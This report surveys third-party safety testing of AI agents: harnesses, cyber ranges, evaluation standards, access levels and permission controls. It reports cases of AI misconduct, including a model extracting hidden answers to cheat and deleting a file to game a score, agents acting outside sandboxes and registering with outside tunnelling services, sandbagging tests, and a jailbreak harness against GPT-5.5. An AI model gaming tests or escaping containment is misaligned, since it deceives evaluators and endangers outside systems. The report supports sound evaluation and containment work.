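# Third-party safety testing of AI agents with tools and internet access: what current standards cover and what a shared protocol would need to specify

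## How outside organisations test AI agents

In third-party safety testing of AI, an organisation other than the company that developed a model examines it. Evaluators look for abilities that could do serious harm, especially skill at breaking into computer systems and knowledge useful for chemical or biological weapons. They often work shortly before a model's release, while the developer can still change its safeguards or plans. Increasingly, they test agents, which are AI models connected to tools that let them take many steps and change things in their environment.

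### From questions to goals

Early tests treated a model as a chatbot. The evaluator typed in a question, often a multiple-choice one, and an expert or a second program graded the model's answer. The answers had no effect outside the conversation.

An evaluator starts an agent test by giving the agent a goal, such as repairing a broken program. The agent might list the files on a machine, open one, write a correction, run it, read the error message and try something else. Each step can alter the machine, and an early mistake may rule out options the agent needs much later. The evaluator therefore has to provide an environment for the agent to work in and examine what the agent did there as well as its final answer.

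The evaluator also has to supply a harness, which is the software that gives a model prompts, tools, memory and retries during a test. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), a harness that tracks progress and retries failed actions may let a model finish a task that it never completes in a simpler harness. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the harness condensed the earlier part of the session and kept what was relevant. A larger budget of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) can also improve results. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised the budget in one exercise from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the top of that range. An agent's test score therefore depends on the harness and budget as well as the model.

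### Who tests, and what each party brings

The developer supplies the model and usually gives testers more than the public version. For a test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" variant, the model's raw written reasoning, a guide to setting up the harness, and answers to a questionnaire about risk (METR, 2026). No outsider could have obtained most of this without OpenAI's consent.

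Some evaluators are businesses, such as Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), which builds simulated computer networks and attack scenarios for AI companies. It raised $80 million in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million and counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among its clients, according to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company uses such partners because they offer more varied scenarios than it could build alone and because they assess its models independently. That independence is limited, since the firm's customers are the companies whose models it examines. The outside firm also does not always design the whole test. In some of Anthropic's tests, it built the simulated network while Anthropic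 wrote the instructions to the model.

METR, a non-profit, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents. It is funded by donations and has never accepted funding from AI companies, though it discloses that it uses significant quantities of free tokens from them. Apollo Research works on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. *A Science of Scheming* lists pre-deployment tests of frontier systems among the organisation's activities. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was changing from a non-profit to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, because it expected demand for its tests to outgrow what a non-profit could serve. It has taken investors' money and is building a product for monitoring coding agents.

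Governments have their own evaluators. The UK's AISI, which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, can draw on government knowledge of national-security threats that private testers lack. It also wrote Inspect, a free software framework for running tests. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published under its old name, AISI judged the science too young for outside tests to certify that a system is safe.

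The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its mandate, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators and to lead unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISSI had funding of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. NIST does, however, list a CAISSI draft on measuring how much AI helps its users, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

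### One test from agreement to report

The most common test of hacking ability is the capture-the-flag exercise, a format borrowed from human hacking competitions. The agent must break into a simulated target and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag.

Such a test starts with paperwork, such as the standard non-disclosure agreement under which METR examined GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that only the METR researchers directly involved learn about an unreleased model, and that they discuss it by codename. UK AISI has used two sets of codenames, one for companies and one for individual exercises. Evaluators also need to protect their test tasks, because a developer that recorded them could train a later model on them, even by accident. For this reason, AISI mentions that evaluators may need guarantees against logging.

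Testers have little time once they get access to a model. Irregular typically has about 48 to 72 hours to return results, according to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*. AISI dealt with the same pressure by doing as much as possible before its staff began work on the model, including designing, reviewing and approving the experiments and drafting the report of results. Its quickest automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting, and its most thorough took several weeks.

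Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that designers should decide what a test contains by working backwards from the decision it will inform. Their example is an official deciding whether to allow the release of a model that might help software developers attack the power plants or waterworks that employ them. These developers already know the target, so the model's ability to move between machines inside the network matters much more than its ability to research the target from outside. The designers then set a threshold before testing, such as the model producing code that spreads through the network and does damage in 10% of attempts. Setting it early lets the parties settle what counts as dangerous before the results give them something to gain or lose by the answer.

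The evaluator next builds the target inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching other systems. A simple challenge may need only one or two machines. A larger one needs a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes ranges with several operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive software. The evaluator hides the flag somewhere in the network, then gives the agent a fictional scenario and a starting point. In the exercises that Anthropic describes, the agent is not told which method to use.

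The harness then sends the task to the model, which replies with a command. The harness executes the command in the sandbox and returns the output, and the model chooses its next command. This loop continues until the agent submits the flag, stops trying or uses up its budget. One attempt by one agent at one task is called a run, which can last for hundreds of turns.

Evaluators repeat runs because the same agent may succeed once and fail the next time. In AISI's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took over an entire simulated corporate network, a sequence of 32 steps, in 3 out of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. With only one attempt, AISI would probably have recorded a failure. Irregular runs at least thousands of simulations before a release, covering the new model and at least one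 older model for comparison. When Anthropic reviewed its past cyber tests in July 2026, it had 141,006 runs to check, far too many for people to read in full.

Each run leaves a transcript, the record of everything the agent wrote and did. A program can score the run automatically by checking whether the agent submitted the right flag. But an agent that completes nine-tenths of an attack and fails at the end scores zero, the same as one that never got started, so some designers give marks for intermediate steps. A passing score can also be misleading. Gekker and colleagues describe a debugging task that scored an AI system on reproducing the contents of a file. The system deleted the file, submitted an empty answer, and earned a nearly perfect score.

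METR had the same problem on a larger scale with GPT-5.6 Sol. It was estimating the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. From the same transcripts, METR estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours if it counted those attempts as failures, more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, and 71 hours if it excluded them, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours for the last estimate. METR did not regard any of these as a robust measurement.

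Testing ends with a report to the developer, which is sometimes also made public. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's text. METR said the review did not change its conclusions or tone, but warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, and that readers should not mistake the exercise for formal oversight.

### Why evaluators want realism, and what it risks

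A test is useful only if success in it is evidence of what the model could do outside the test. Gekker and colleagues use the example of finding software flaws to show how hard such a test is to design. If the flaw appeared in the model's training data, the model may remember it. If the flaw is absent from that data but documented online, an agent with a search tool can look it up. Cutting off internet access prevents this, but real attackers have that access, so the test no longer resembles the threat.

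Designers have responded by making the simulations richer. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* describes a progression from multiple-choice questions to capture-the-flag challenges, then to tests of single skills such as exploiting a known weakness, and finally to whole operations in which the agent must chain many skills. Models had mostly mastered the single-skill tests, so these no longer distinguished strong models from one another. AISI likewise moved from public capture-the-flag challenges to ranges of its own design. However, the simulated network that Claude Mythos Preview took over had no active defenders, so the test did not show how the model would fare against a company that was watching for attacks. Irregular also maintains that some scenarios need controlled internet access to resemble a real attack.

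Each of these steps towards realism also makes the test more hazardous. If a chatbot answers a dangerous question during a test, the evaluator can keep the answer private. But an agent in a capture-the-flag exercise carries out an attack with working tools, and its commands would do real damage if they reached a machine outside the sandbox. Evaluators often switch off a model's safeguards to see its full ability, which Anthropic considers safe only if the test is properly contained. The people who build the sandbox must also decide how strong to make it before they know what the new model can do, since the test is meant to find that out.

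In July and August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI (2026) and UK AISI each disclosed tests in which agents had acted on systems outside the simulation, and EDRM described a related case at Meta. Some of the tests took place in outside evaluators' environments and others in a developer's own.

### Measuring well and testing safely

The rest of this report deals with two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether a test's score supports the claim someone wants to draw from it. The second is whether the evaluator runs the test safely, so that the agent interacts only with systems and people it has permission to interact with, and someone notices quickly if it goes beyond them.

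A test can be safe to run but measure an agent's behaviour poorly, or the reverse. A multiple-choice paper puts nobody at risk but reveals little about how an agent would behave on a network. METR had trouble measuring GPT-5.6 Sol because the cheating it described exploited weaknesses in the test itself. An exercise on the live internet might give better evidence about real attacks than any sealed range, but it might also harm people outside the test.

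Sometimes a single precaution makes a test both safer and more valid. If an agent leaves its simulated target and attacks a stranger's website, the test is unsafe and no longer measures what it was meant to measure. Evaluators can catch both this and ordinary cheating by reading transcripts carefully. Both arguably happen because the agent has found a route to its goal that the designer did not foresee. Internet access is harder to handle because the evaluator may have to give up some realism for safety.

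Advice on testing has tended to treat the accuracy of scores separately from the containment of agents. In May 2026, OpenAI recommended that evaluators look for shortcuts, refusals, leaked answers, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance, all of which distort a score. It did not include containment in its list of what a report should cover. In August, after the incidents, OpenAI promised to review how it and its partners agree on scope, isolate tests, handle credentials, monitor agents and decide when to stop.

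## What standards for measuring and reporting say about agents

Four main documents offer evaluators guidance on how to measure a model and report the result. Two come from governments and two from the AI industry, and no law requires anyone to follow them.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments*, dated 4 August 2025, is the oldest of these documents. The Forum is an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, and its report describes how member firms use outside assessors or have considered using them. The Forum calls these "current and emerging practices rather than prescribed standards" and says no such standards existed at the time.

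On 30 January 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, released a draft called NIST AI 800-2 on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary, and lists outside evaluators among the intended readers. The comment period closed on 31 March. No later version seems to have appeared. NIST's list of updates from its AI centre showed none in early December, but it also omits the January draft. Voluntary guidance can still gain force when others build on it. The Box Commons, in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), pointed out that test results increasingly feed into credentials, regulatory compliance and insurance, and asked NIST to address testing for certification.

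OpenAI published its playbook on 29 May 2026 for evaluators and the bodies now writing national and international standards. The playbook is advice, but OpenAI also decides who may test its unreleased models.

The newest document is *Best Practice*, a guide to the automated evaluation of language models by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Network was formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They reached a preliminary consensus in San Diego in December 2025, which NIST published in February in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). UK AISI announced the full guide on 23 July in *International evaluation best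 practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The first disclosures about agents leaving their tests came that same month, but much of the guide was probably drafted earlier, because the access dates in its bibliography are all 27 March.

### What evaluators should decide and disclose

OpenAI asks evaluators to first decide which claim a test should support, because different claims need different harnesses. Its playbook covers three kinds of claim. In the table, elicitation means drawing out abilities that a model might not show by default.

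| Claim | Harness it needs | Evidence to report |
|---|---|---|
| The system can do tasks of a certain type when the set-up draws out its strongest credible performance | The strongest credible set-up, with the tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have | Harness, tools, elicitation guidance, budget, and why the set-up is a fair stand-in for the claimed ability |
| One system outperforms another | Identical tasks, scoring and budget, with one shared harness or a standard set of harnesses chosen in advance | Tasks, tools, scoring, harness, budget, cost and known limitations |
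| The safeguards hold against a certain kind of attack | A set-up that produces the strongest credible attack by the relevant adversary | The behaviour at issue, the safeguards in place, the attack strategy, the harness and the effort allowed |

A plain standard harness may rank two models fairly but understate what both could do with better tools. An evaluator looking for a model's upper limit should improve the harness as far as is feasible. If the score is still rising at the end, OpenAI wants the report to call the result a lower bound. Where the evaluator can repeat attempts, the expected cost of one success may be more informative than the success rate, because even a low rate can matter in practice if an attacker can afford to keep trying.

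The playbook's example for comparisons is METR's work on time horizons, which applies the same tasks, scoring and small set of harnesses to every system in a batch. When METR enlarged its task set and moved to different testing software, it retested the models to avoid mixing old and new scores. The example for safeguards is UK AISI's attack on GPT-5.5, in which experts found a jailbreak, a way of getting past the safeguards, that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that reapplied the jailbreak throughout long sessions. A tester who tried only simple prompts could have claimed only that the safeguards resist simple prompts. OpenAI also warns that an unrealistically large budget can make an attack look more likely or more severe than it is.

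Whichever claim they choose, evaluators should look for several problems that can distort a score. The most familiar is reward hacking, the kind of cheating METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol. An earlier model, GPT-5.4, also did it, and its estimated time horizon fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6 when METR excluded those successes. Refusals lower scores, so a report should give the number of attempts they affected. Contamination occurs when the model remembers answers from training or looks them up. To address it, OpenAI recommends favoring private or new tasks and checking whether the model can recite details of a task before solving it. Some tasks are also broken, with a wrong answer key, a missing file or the solution left in the project's history.

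Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is the hardest to rule out. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for it by letting the model understand that high scores might lead its developer to block its release or make it unlearn what it knew. The model answered correctly anyway. But Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's reasoning that it suspected a test of its alignment in 52% of the samples, compared with none of the comparison samples. The result may therefore be weaker evidence of how the model would behave if it suspected nothing.

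Under OpenAI's proposal, a report would state the claim and describe the tasks well enough for readers to see which skills they exercise. It would identify the tested system by model, reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards. It would also give the budget in turns, tokens, attempts, time and money, explain how the harness elicited the result, and describe the validity checks and their effect on the score. Security or confidentiality may justify leaving some of this out. The list does not cover the agent's scope, its outbound access, how its machine is isolated or whether anyone can stop it. For example, readers would learn that the agent had a web browser but not which sites it could reach.

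OpenAI also asks outside testers to run at least a baseline through Codex when they assess its models. This is reasonable because customers are likely to use the same interface. But it also means that OpenAI supplies part of the setup used to test its own models, so evaluators would do well to report results from their own harness too.

The Network's guide is more useful on experimental procedure. It warns that adjusting prompts and settings on the same questions that produce the final score is an especially common and damaging mistake. As a rule of thumb, it suggests exploring with 2 to 5 questions, tuning on 70 to 80% of the set and holding back the remaining 20 to 30% for the reported result. It also recommends trying each item several times, starting with small runs before paying for a full one, and reporting whether the model's safeguards were on or off and why. It advises evaluators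 to keep complete logs, including the model's interactions with its environment, and to record the model version, the hosting company and the exact version of the test code. If another model does the grading, the guide recommends that people check a sample of its marks.

The Frontier Model Forum focuses more on the purpose of outside assessors. They may confirm a developer's own work by repeating its tests, reviewing its methods or checking whether its results support its conclusion about safety. They may instead test the model with their own methods, or contribute expertise that the developer lacks, for example in biosecurity. The access they need depends on the task. Repeating a test may require a nearly identical model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, whereas an independent search for dangerous abilities may benefit from a version with less safety training. For hacking tests in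 particular, the Forum wants reviewers to question whether capture-the-flag exercises measure real offensive ability or only skill at puzzles.

There is no agreement yet on how much of this evaluators should publish. The Canadian AI Safety Institute argues for maximum transparency by default in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED). According to UK AISI's summary of the argument, evaluators would still withhold details that could help attackers or spoil future tests, such as datasets on weapons or hacking. The Network has also discussed a common template for reports, but UK AISI says it is still undecided how flexible a template should be.

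Current practice falls far short of these recommendations. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) ran automated checks on more than 100,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same thing, the outsiders reported 16.6% of these settings and the developers none. Only one party had reported on 98.2% of the pairings of model and benchmark, so readers usually had no second report to check a score against. Evaluators and developers often leave out even a setting as simple as the prompt template, so adding containment to a voluntary checklist would probably not get it reported either.

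### The joint exercise on testing agents

Members of the Network had already tried testing agents together. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, published in July 2025, lists participants from every current member of the Network except the United States, with the European Commission representing the EU. The group had learned from two earlier joint exercises that small changes in method can greatly alter results, so it used this one to study the methods rather than rank the models.

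Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It used about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 simulated tools in nine languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. Two models acted as agents and two others judged whether the agents had behaved safely, while people checked the verdicts in each language. Even in the best combinations of model and risk, the agents passed only about 60 to 70% of tasks, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise built on conversations. The participants caution that the two exercises used different models and topics and that the dataset was small.

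The two judges also did poorly, disagreeing with the human reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time. In most languages they were too lenient because they missed nuance and inconsistencies. A year later, the Network published a guide that recommends using models to scan transcripts when there are too many for people to read. The guide tells evaluators to check these scanners against human labels, and the judges' results in the exercise are a strong reason to do so.

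The participants also learned that a task's outcome alone is not enough to judge an agent. An agent may reason its way towards something harmful and then fail to carry it out, so evaluators should record its reasoning and assess each step. Unrealistic tools caused errors and may have revealed to the models that they were in a simulation. Translating the tests required deciding whether to translate the names of the tools as well as the task, a problem that chatbot tests do not have.

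The UK led the other strand, on hacking. Evaluators from the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open-source models on the same two public sets of challenges, Cybench and Intercode. They began with identical settings, allowing ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each team then varied something, such as the agent's tools, instructions or temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's output is). One model became less accurate as the temperature rose and the other hardly changed, so the participants recommend finding good settings for each model on a few tasks before the full test. They also advise setting the token limit past the point where more tokens stop helping. Finally, they advise checking that every task is solvable, because in 13 to 40% of the tasks that the models failed, the agent had run into faults in its virtual machine, the simulated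 computer it worked on.

AISI introduces the exercise by warning that people have less oversight of what agents do in the real world, but the lessons it reports concern scores, settings, translation and grading. The participants varied the agents' tools to see whether this affected success, but AISI reports no lesson about isolating an agent or limiting what its tools can reach. These precautions may have seemed unnecessary with simulated tools and public puzzles, although Anthropic's incidents later arose in exercises whose targets were also supposed to be simulated.

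*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines how independent Kenya was in the exercise. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated the dataset into Kiswahili and helped to analyse the hacking transcripts. But Singapore ran the tests on its own platform and supplied the grading guides, and it is unclear from the records whether Kenya could have started further runs itself. The paper applies AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and finds that Kenya did not meet it on independent access because others had set the rules. Applied in this way, AEF-1 covers who controls a test, not what the agent may do during it.

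### Tools, internet access and sandboxes

The measurement documents mention the features that make agent tests hazardous, usually because those features can also distort a score. The Network excludes agent tests from the scope of its guide. It notes that many of the guide's practices still apply to them, but that agent tests raise further "methodological considerations", including the configuration of sandboxes. For these it refers readers to other work, such as the American draft and an example protocol from METR.

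The guide returns to the subject in a passage on cheating, which notes that models may search online for benchmark answers or find solution files left in the test environment. Its remedies include "disabling internet access where not essential, sandboxing environments carefully" and scanning transcripts. These precautions would also make a test safer. But for tests that need the internet, the guide doesn't explain which sites to allow, how to monitor traffic or whom to tell if the agent attacks a real system.

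Work by NIST's AI centre on cheating shows the same priorities in more detail. It reports that some agents solved Cybench challenges by finding the flags or complete walkthroughs online. For SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents must fix old bugs in real open-source software, the centre had given agents internet access so that they could install packages. This also let them look up newer versions of the software that already contained the fix. The centre's staff suggest closing such loopholes, stating the rules clearly in the prompt and agreeing for each benchmark what agents may and may not use. The last suggestion comes close to a standard for permissions, but its stated purpose is to make results comparable and cheating easier to spot. A rule in a prompt also does not stop an agent that ignores or misreads it.

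Some passages do treat agents as a source of danger. The Network's glossary says that sandboxing an agent "reduces security risks and makes evaluations more portable", and that agents typically work in sandboxes "for safe operation". But the Network defines a sandbox as something that keeps an agent from affecting "the rest of the system", which suggests the evaluator's own machine more than someone else's website. The Network also does not say how strong a sandbox should be or who should test it.

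The Frontier Model Forum comes closer to a requirement, saying that assessors should give "sufficient security guarantees", particularly if they receive models with fewer safety measures than the public version. The measures it lists for this are data handling, confidentiality agreements and access controls. These help prevent a careless evaluator from exposing the developer's secrets, but they do little to protect outsiders from the agent. The Forum mentions "secure testing environments for dangerous capabilities" only in its closing list of work still to do.

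OpenAI's playbook has one such remark, in a footnote: harnesses that let a model work for longer may "change the kinds of unintended behavior evaluators need to monitor". The playbook calls for more research but does not discuss the point further.

Even with these clauses, the documents treat agents mainly as a measurement problem. An evaluator could run an agent with an unnoticed route to the internet and still meet every condition in all three. The American draft may do more, since the Network recommends it on sandbox configuration. But when NIST announced the draft, it said the purpose was to support the validity, transparency and reproducibility of evaluations.

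Good measurement can still make accidents easier to find. An evaluator who keeps full logs of an agent's interactions with its environment can search them later for accidents, as Anthropic did with its past cyber tests. Small trial runs may expose a badly configured network before the evaluator runs thousands of attempts on it. Logs help only after the agent has acted, unless someone reads them during the test.

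More guidance is planned. In August, NIST (2026) announced a general framework for assessing the real-world effects of AI systems, including agents. It has dealt separately with incidents during training and testing. The Network's members intend to agree on further best practices and, according to UK AISI, will pay particular attention to "agentic capabilities". That phrase suggests the new guidance will cover measuring what agents can do, but it is unclear whether it will also cover containing them.

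## Permissions: the model access, tools and credentials granted for a test

An agent test involves two separate sets of permissions. The developer gives the evaluator access to the model, some information about it and time to test it. The evaluator then decides what the agent can use during the test, such as a command line, a login or internet access. The two sets can differ widely in scope. An evaluator may have deep access to a model but only let it answer questions, or may know little about the model but give it working attack tools and a network connection.

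### What the developer grants the evaluator

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which turns the AI Act's duties for model developers into commitments they can sign, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the word. To define it, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) proposed three levels of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Each level combines access to the model, information about it and time to evaluate it.

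At AL1, or black-box access, evaluators send inputs and read outputs but cannot look inside the model. They still get much more than the public does, including versions from several points in training, the model's raw written reasoning, a variant without safety training and a switch for the safety filters. The developer also discloses the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) and how its safeguards work. With this access, evaluators can find obvious weaknesses and offer basic assurance, which Charnock and colleagues consider suitable for a minor update or a low-risk model. They cannot show that a dangerous ability is absent, because no set of prompts covers everything a user might type. The variant without safety training is also a risk, since a malicious evaluator could use it to help with a real cyberattack.

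AL2, or grey-box access, lets the evaluator train the model further on chosen data (fine-tuning). The evaluator can also see the probability the model assigned to each token it produced, and how the safety filters responded. Fine-tuning may bring out abilities that prompting misses, so it gives a more reliable upper limit on what the model can do. The probabilities allow more precise estimates from fewer attempts, but an outsider could also use them to work out the model's size and design. A leaked record of successful ways past the filters would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues suggest this level for releases with a significant jump in ability, and they think developers could offer it today.

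AL3, or white-box access, lets the evaluator read and alter the activity inside the network, train the model towards a custom objective and inspect the filters directly. The developer also provides full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data. White-box methods can reveal abilities and hidden behaviour, including sandbagging, that no prompt would expose. They also make it easier to reconstruct parts of the model, possibly even its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping the weights on its own servers or having evaluators work on site. When Charnock and colleagues wrote, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

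Evaluators get at least 20 business days at the first two access levels and more at AL3. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Irregular usually has even less. An evaluator can therefore have a given level of model access without enough time to use it.

### The risks of each kind of access

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) used the three levels in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Google supported the project, which drew on 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators, government and elsewhere. The study assigns some items to different levels, such as raw reasoning and the system prompt, which it puts in AL2 whereas Charnock and colleagues include them in AL1. Two parties who agree on "AL1" could therefore expect different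 things, so a contract would be clearer if it listed the items.

The study's main product is a matrix of access types and security risks. Some of the risks are to the model itself. An adversary may copy it (model theft), learn enough about how it was made to build a similar one (capability reconstruction) or tamper with it (manipulation). Safety bypass covers jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Weaponisation means an adversary uses the model's abilities to do harm in the world. The remaining risks are that secrets are accidentally exposed, credentials are stolen, or an adversary exploits access left open after its authorised period.

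A high rating means the attack would be significantly harder without that type of access. A medium rating means the access meaningfully helps, and a low rating means its contribution is limited or indirect. Hurel and colleagues treat the ratings as indicative. They marked a risk as not applicable where it does not appear in a row.

| Access granted | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Safety bypass | Model theft, weaponisation, stolen credentials, lasting access | Capability reconstruction, accidental exposure |
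| Model internals, reading only | Model theft, accidental exposure | Capability reconstruction, safety bypass, weaponisation, stolen credentials | None |
| Model internals, with changes | Manipulation, safety bypass, weaponisation, lasting access | Model theft, accidental exposure, stolen credentials | None |
| Configuration | None | Safety bypass, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, lasting access | Manipulation |
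| Training data | Capability reconstruction, accidental exposure | Manipulation, weaponisation, stolen credentials | Safety bypass |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure | Capability reconstruction, safety bypass, stolen credentials | Manipulation, weaponisation |
| Environment and tools | Lasting access | Safety bypass | None |
| Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials, lasting access | Model theft, manipulation, weaponisation, accidental exposure | Capability reconstruction, safety bypass |

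The row for environment and tools matters most for agents, because it covers code execution, network connections and login tokens. Its one high rating is for lasting access, because the attacker depends on the connected tool to get in. For example, an evaluator might connect a model to a file-handling tool with an undetected backdoor for a two-week test. When the test ends, the evaluator's staff move on, but the tool is still running and its token still works. An attacker who knows about the backdoor can then reach whatever the token opens.

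Hurel and colleagues propose several controls for this risk. The developer would set credentials to expire automatically. The developer and evaluator would together check who still has access, complete a checklist when the test ends, look for dormant accounts and write an end date into the contract. In the example, automatic expiry would make the token useless to the attacker. The backdoored tool would stay on the evaluator's machine until someone removed it, so the checklist has to cover software as well as logins.

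### Testing with safeguards disabled

Evaluators who ask a developer to disable safeguards may mean either of two changes. The developer can switch off the cyber classifiers, which are filters run alongside a model to block requests or outputs useful for cyberattacks. The model itself stays the same and may still refuse a request. Or the developer can supply a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. This model rarely refuses, but a classifier could still block what it writes. Charnock and colleagues list the two changes separately, and a developer can grant one without the other.

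With a closed model, either change needs the developer's consent, because the developer holds the variants and runs the filters. Once the developer has consented, the evaluator may make the change itself. In the UK AISI test that began on 25 July 2026, AISI disabled the cyber classifiers on GPT-5.6 Sol to measure the model's underlying ability and also gave the agents live internet access. The review that OpenAI promised in August also covers how it assesses requests for either change. In its account of the test, OpenAI does not state who approved combining disabled classifiers with live internet access, or on what conditions.

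Disabling a classifier can make a test more informative, but it also removes a layer of protection for outsiders. A classifier that blocks attack commands would ruin a hacking test because it cannot easily tell a simulated target from a real one, but it might also block an attack on a stranger's website. With the classifier off, the remaining protections are the model's training, its instructions and the containment around it. A helpful-only model lacks much of the protection that training provides, and its instructions may be wrong or incomplete.

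Evaluators would still need containment if they left the safeguards on. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November, warns organisations against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. An evaluator could also keep the classifier running but have it raise alerts instead of blocking. In a hacking test the alerts would be constant, so they would be useful only if someone combined them with a record of where each command was going.

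Developers "frequently provide" the American government's testing centre, CAISSI (then CAISI), with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, so that it can thoroughly assess risks to national security, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. On 5 May 2026, the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover tests before and after release and allow testing in classified environments. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported that the new agreements build on those that Anthropic and OpenAI made in August 2024, which the centre has since renegotiated.

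NIST's announcement describes supplying models with reduced safeguards as common practice. It does not mention any duty on companies to supply these models, any procedure for approving them, or any requirements for how the centre must contain them. Classified facilities may well contain an agent more securely than an ordinary office network, but NIST does not give that as a reason for using the facilities.

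### What the evaluator grants the agent

Security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, which gives each person or program only the access its task requires. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, applies this principle to agents in training and testing. To follow it, an evaluator must first work out what access the task requires, which differs for each kind of permission.

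Code execution is the broadest permission, because an agent that can run code can write tools that the evaluator never supplied. Removing its web browser does little to limit its access if the network is open, since it can fetch a page with a few lines of code. NIST, NSA and CISA advise using each machine for only one test where possible and restricting communication between agents. They also tell organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses in the set-up.

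If ten agents share one login, an evaluator can't tell from the logs which agent took an action. In September, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) introduced a control that gives each agent its own identity, which the organisation disables once it is no longer needed. Its earlier advice on deployed agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five agencies from allied countries, also recommends distinct identities, according to Mondaq's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*. Agents can also open accounts themselves, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in AISI's test when it registered with outside companies that provide internet addressing and tunnelling services. An evaluator therefore needs to decide whether an agent may create accounts, and to have someone find and close any that it does create.

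A test needs a separate limit on spending, because a cap on tokens restricts only how much the model can write. An agent with a stored payment card could still rent servers or buy stolen passwords. NIST, NSA and CISA count an unauthorised financial transaction as a possible "control incident", their term for significant uninstructed actions that breach an operator's limits. If a test requires a purchase, the evaluator can simulate the shop or provide an account with a small fixed balance.

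The same definition can cover unauthorised contact with outsiders. Mistakes in granting permission to contact outsiders are perhaps the hardest to correct, because nobody can reliably recall an email once a stranger has read it, and the stranger never agreed to take part. For a phishing test, an evaluator can use simulated recipients or volunteers who know about the exercise.

Having a person approve every action would deal with all of these risks, but most runs are too long for this. Microsoft had a similar problem with a deployed product, Azure SRE Agent. Jaloza (2026) explains in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* that human review made the agent safer but less autonomous, while standing credentials, which stay valid between tasks, kept it autonomous but increased the risk. Microsoft responded by moving control out of the model and into the software around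 it. In a test, the harness and the network would enforce the permissions whether or not the agent follows its instructions.

### A credential that lasts for one run

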